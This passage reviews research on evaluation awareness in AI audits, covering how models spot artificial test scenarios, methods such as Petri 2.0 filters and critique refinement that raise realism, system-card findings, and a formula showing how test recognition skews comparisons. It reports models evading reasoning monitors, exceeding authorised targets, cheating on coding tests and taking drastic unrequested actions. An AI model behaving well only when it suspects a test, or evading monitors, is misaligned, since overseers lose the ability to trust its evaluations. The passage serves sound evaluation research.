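Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat the suspicion a model voices as a lower bound on its awareness, and its ability to pick out audits as probably closer to an upper bound. The gap between the two can be wide. In one experiment, a judge model scored how clearly Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.19 to under 0.01, but the realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, meaning that Opus 4.7 could still pick out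 the audit in 89% of pairs when asked. Neither measure shows whether it noticed the test during the audit itself.

### What gives a scenario away

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes between task and environmental cues that a test is artificial. A task may give the agent unusual authority, secret information or contradictory goals, and removing these would often remove what the test is about. Test builders can usually fix environmental cues, such as users who behave implausibly, tool responses that contradict each other and obviously planted temptations.

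Kissane and colleagues examined a judge's reasoning about coding audits that it had correctly identified as audits. The reasons included a "too clean" transcript, an unrealistic user or artificial pressure from the user, and inconsistent tool results. Most of these reasons appeared less often when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Inconsistent tool results came up slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. Simulators' poor handling of state therefore makes tests less realistic as well as less accurate, and keeping the files in ordinary code should help with both.

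Making individual messages more realistic may do little to make a whole audit harder to recognise as artificial. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes models trained to write user prompts that are harder to distinguish from real ones. The individual prompts became more realistic, but whole audits of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) remained as easy to recognise as before. The authors attribute this to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations.

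Some real tasks look like tests. When Kissane and colleagues had a judge compare real transcripts with each other, it rated the conversations with harmful requests as the least realistic. A safety test that scores below 50% may therefore be as realistic as its subject allows. A fair comparison would use real transcripts of similarly unusual situations, which are difficult to collect.

### How far realism measures help

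Petri 2.0 added a filter that reads each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if the action seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the scenario instructions with more concrete detail. On Claude models, the median relative drop in voiced suspicion was 37.2% with the filter alone, 21.7% with the new instructions alone and 47.3% with both.

Later methods tried to improve the win rate. In critique refinement, a copy of the agent under test criticises each draft action and picks the version most like real use. Another method runs the agent inside real agent software, such as Claude Code. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes furthest by starting each audit with the beginning of a real session.

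| Change to the audit | Agent tested | Win rate without it | Win rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts, tools and code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Critique refinement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Critique refinement | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Critique refinement | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Critique refinement | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Real agent software, coding tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
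| Real agent software, coding tasks | GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Continuing a real session | Three agents together | 29% | 42% |

The rows used different judges and comparison transcripts, so only the change within a row is very informative. The last row is still the most encouraging, because the real sessions scored 43%. However, the method requires access to real sessions, and the agent continues from a history it did not produce, as in a frozen item.

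The critique refinement figures may be somewhat inflated, because copies of the same model chose the actions and later judged the win rate. However, the agents also voiced less suspicion, as scored by two other models, though the drop was less clear for GPT-5.5. The method is also expensive. Ahlqvist and colleagues had to let an ordinary audit run for up to 235 turns, instead of 30, to match its cost.

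It can also pull an audit away from its subject. For GPT-5.5, a score for keeping to the assigned scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The team replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, and the score recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the criticism. About 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. There were only ten audits per condition, but the experiment shows how replacing the model in one role at a time can identify which role causes a distortion, whereas replacing it in every role at once would show only that a distortion exists.

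Making tests more realistic doesn't change behaviour in a consistent way. Giving the auditor real resources did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tests. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, *Gram*, a similar framework for auditing Gemini agents, found that realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to near zero. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' own audits, critique refinement raised the scores for concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered the score in GPT-5.5.

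The transcripts suggest that the realistic audits tested different things, so a higher score is not proof that the agent had behaved better before because it suspected a test. Most of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had been drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the calmer scenarios no longer provoked them. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blatantly harmful requests but often went along with harm hidden in routine work. In Petri 2.0, some agents took fewer actions that nobody had requested after the changes, and Anthropic thinks they probably overlooked opportunities that had become less obvious. To find out whether suspicion itself affects behaviour, a builder has to keep the opportunity equally visible and change only the cues that suggest a test.

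### What the laboratories report

Developers now include such findings in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but had similar results on most alignment evaluations. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which makes counts of how often a model writes that it suspects a test less dependable.

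When a newer model scores about the same as an older one, its score is weaker evidence, because more of its good behaviour may have occurred in situations that it took for tests. Mowshowitz goes further than the scores can show, arguing that evaluations grow more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground.

OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. According to the change log, the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The warning is relevant to a test, reported at launch, of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may well be much better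 behaved, but a reader needs to know how often each model recognised the test before attributing the whole difference to better behaviour.

Rates from different laboratories are rarely comparable. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. This includes more than evaluation awareness, so a metagaming rate can be higher than a Petri awareness rate for the same model. Petri's results also depend on the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that what an auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives, and it reports realism separately for each pair of auditor and agent.

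### When relative comparisons survive

Many people who build these evaluations accept that the absolute scores are unreliable and rely on the differences between agents. Anthropic takes this position on Petri, whose scores depend on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that give an agent the chance to misbehave. The argument is that if every agent faces the same artificial tools, the distortion affects all their scores equally and leaves the differences intact.

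It cancels only if it is about equally large for each agent. Suppose an agent recognises a share *r* of the scenarios as tests. It misbehaves at rate *m* in the scenarios it takes for real and at rate *k* in the others. The observed rate is

(1 − *r*)*m* + *rk*.

Suppose two agents never misbehave when they recognise a test. The first has an *m* of 20% and recognises 10% of the scenarios, so its observed rate is 18%. The second has an *m* of 30% but recognises 60% of the scenarios, so its observed rate is 12% and it wrongly appears to be the better agent. This error is especially likely in comparisons of successive models from one developer, because the newer model is often better at recognising tests.

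A comparison between two agents is more reliable if both recognise the same scenarios as artificial about equally often, measured both by the win rate and by what they say. Their scores should also move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when the builder makes the scenarios more realistic. The results for critique refinement fail this condition, because GPT-5.5's score moved in the opposite direction from those of the other three agents. Stable scores are reassuring only if the agents sometimes mistake the more realistic version for a real one. If the win rate was 3% before the change and 7% after, an agent may have recognised both versions as artificial.

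To check whether a test favours the model that generated it, evaluators can rebuild the test with another developer's model. The agents must rank in the same order on both versions, and the gap between two agents should be larger than the change in scores that the rebuild causes. Petri 2.0 does part of this check by running two auditors from different developers and three judges, so readers who have the separate results can see whether the agents rank the same under both auditors. AppWorld-UL would have to run more agents with each simulated user before readers could make this comparison.

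Relative comparisons also need scores that aren't close to 0% or 100%. If two agents both misbehave in 0% of scenarios, they may be equally safe, or one may have recognised every test as artificial.
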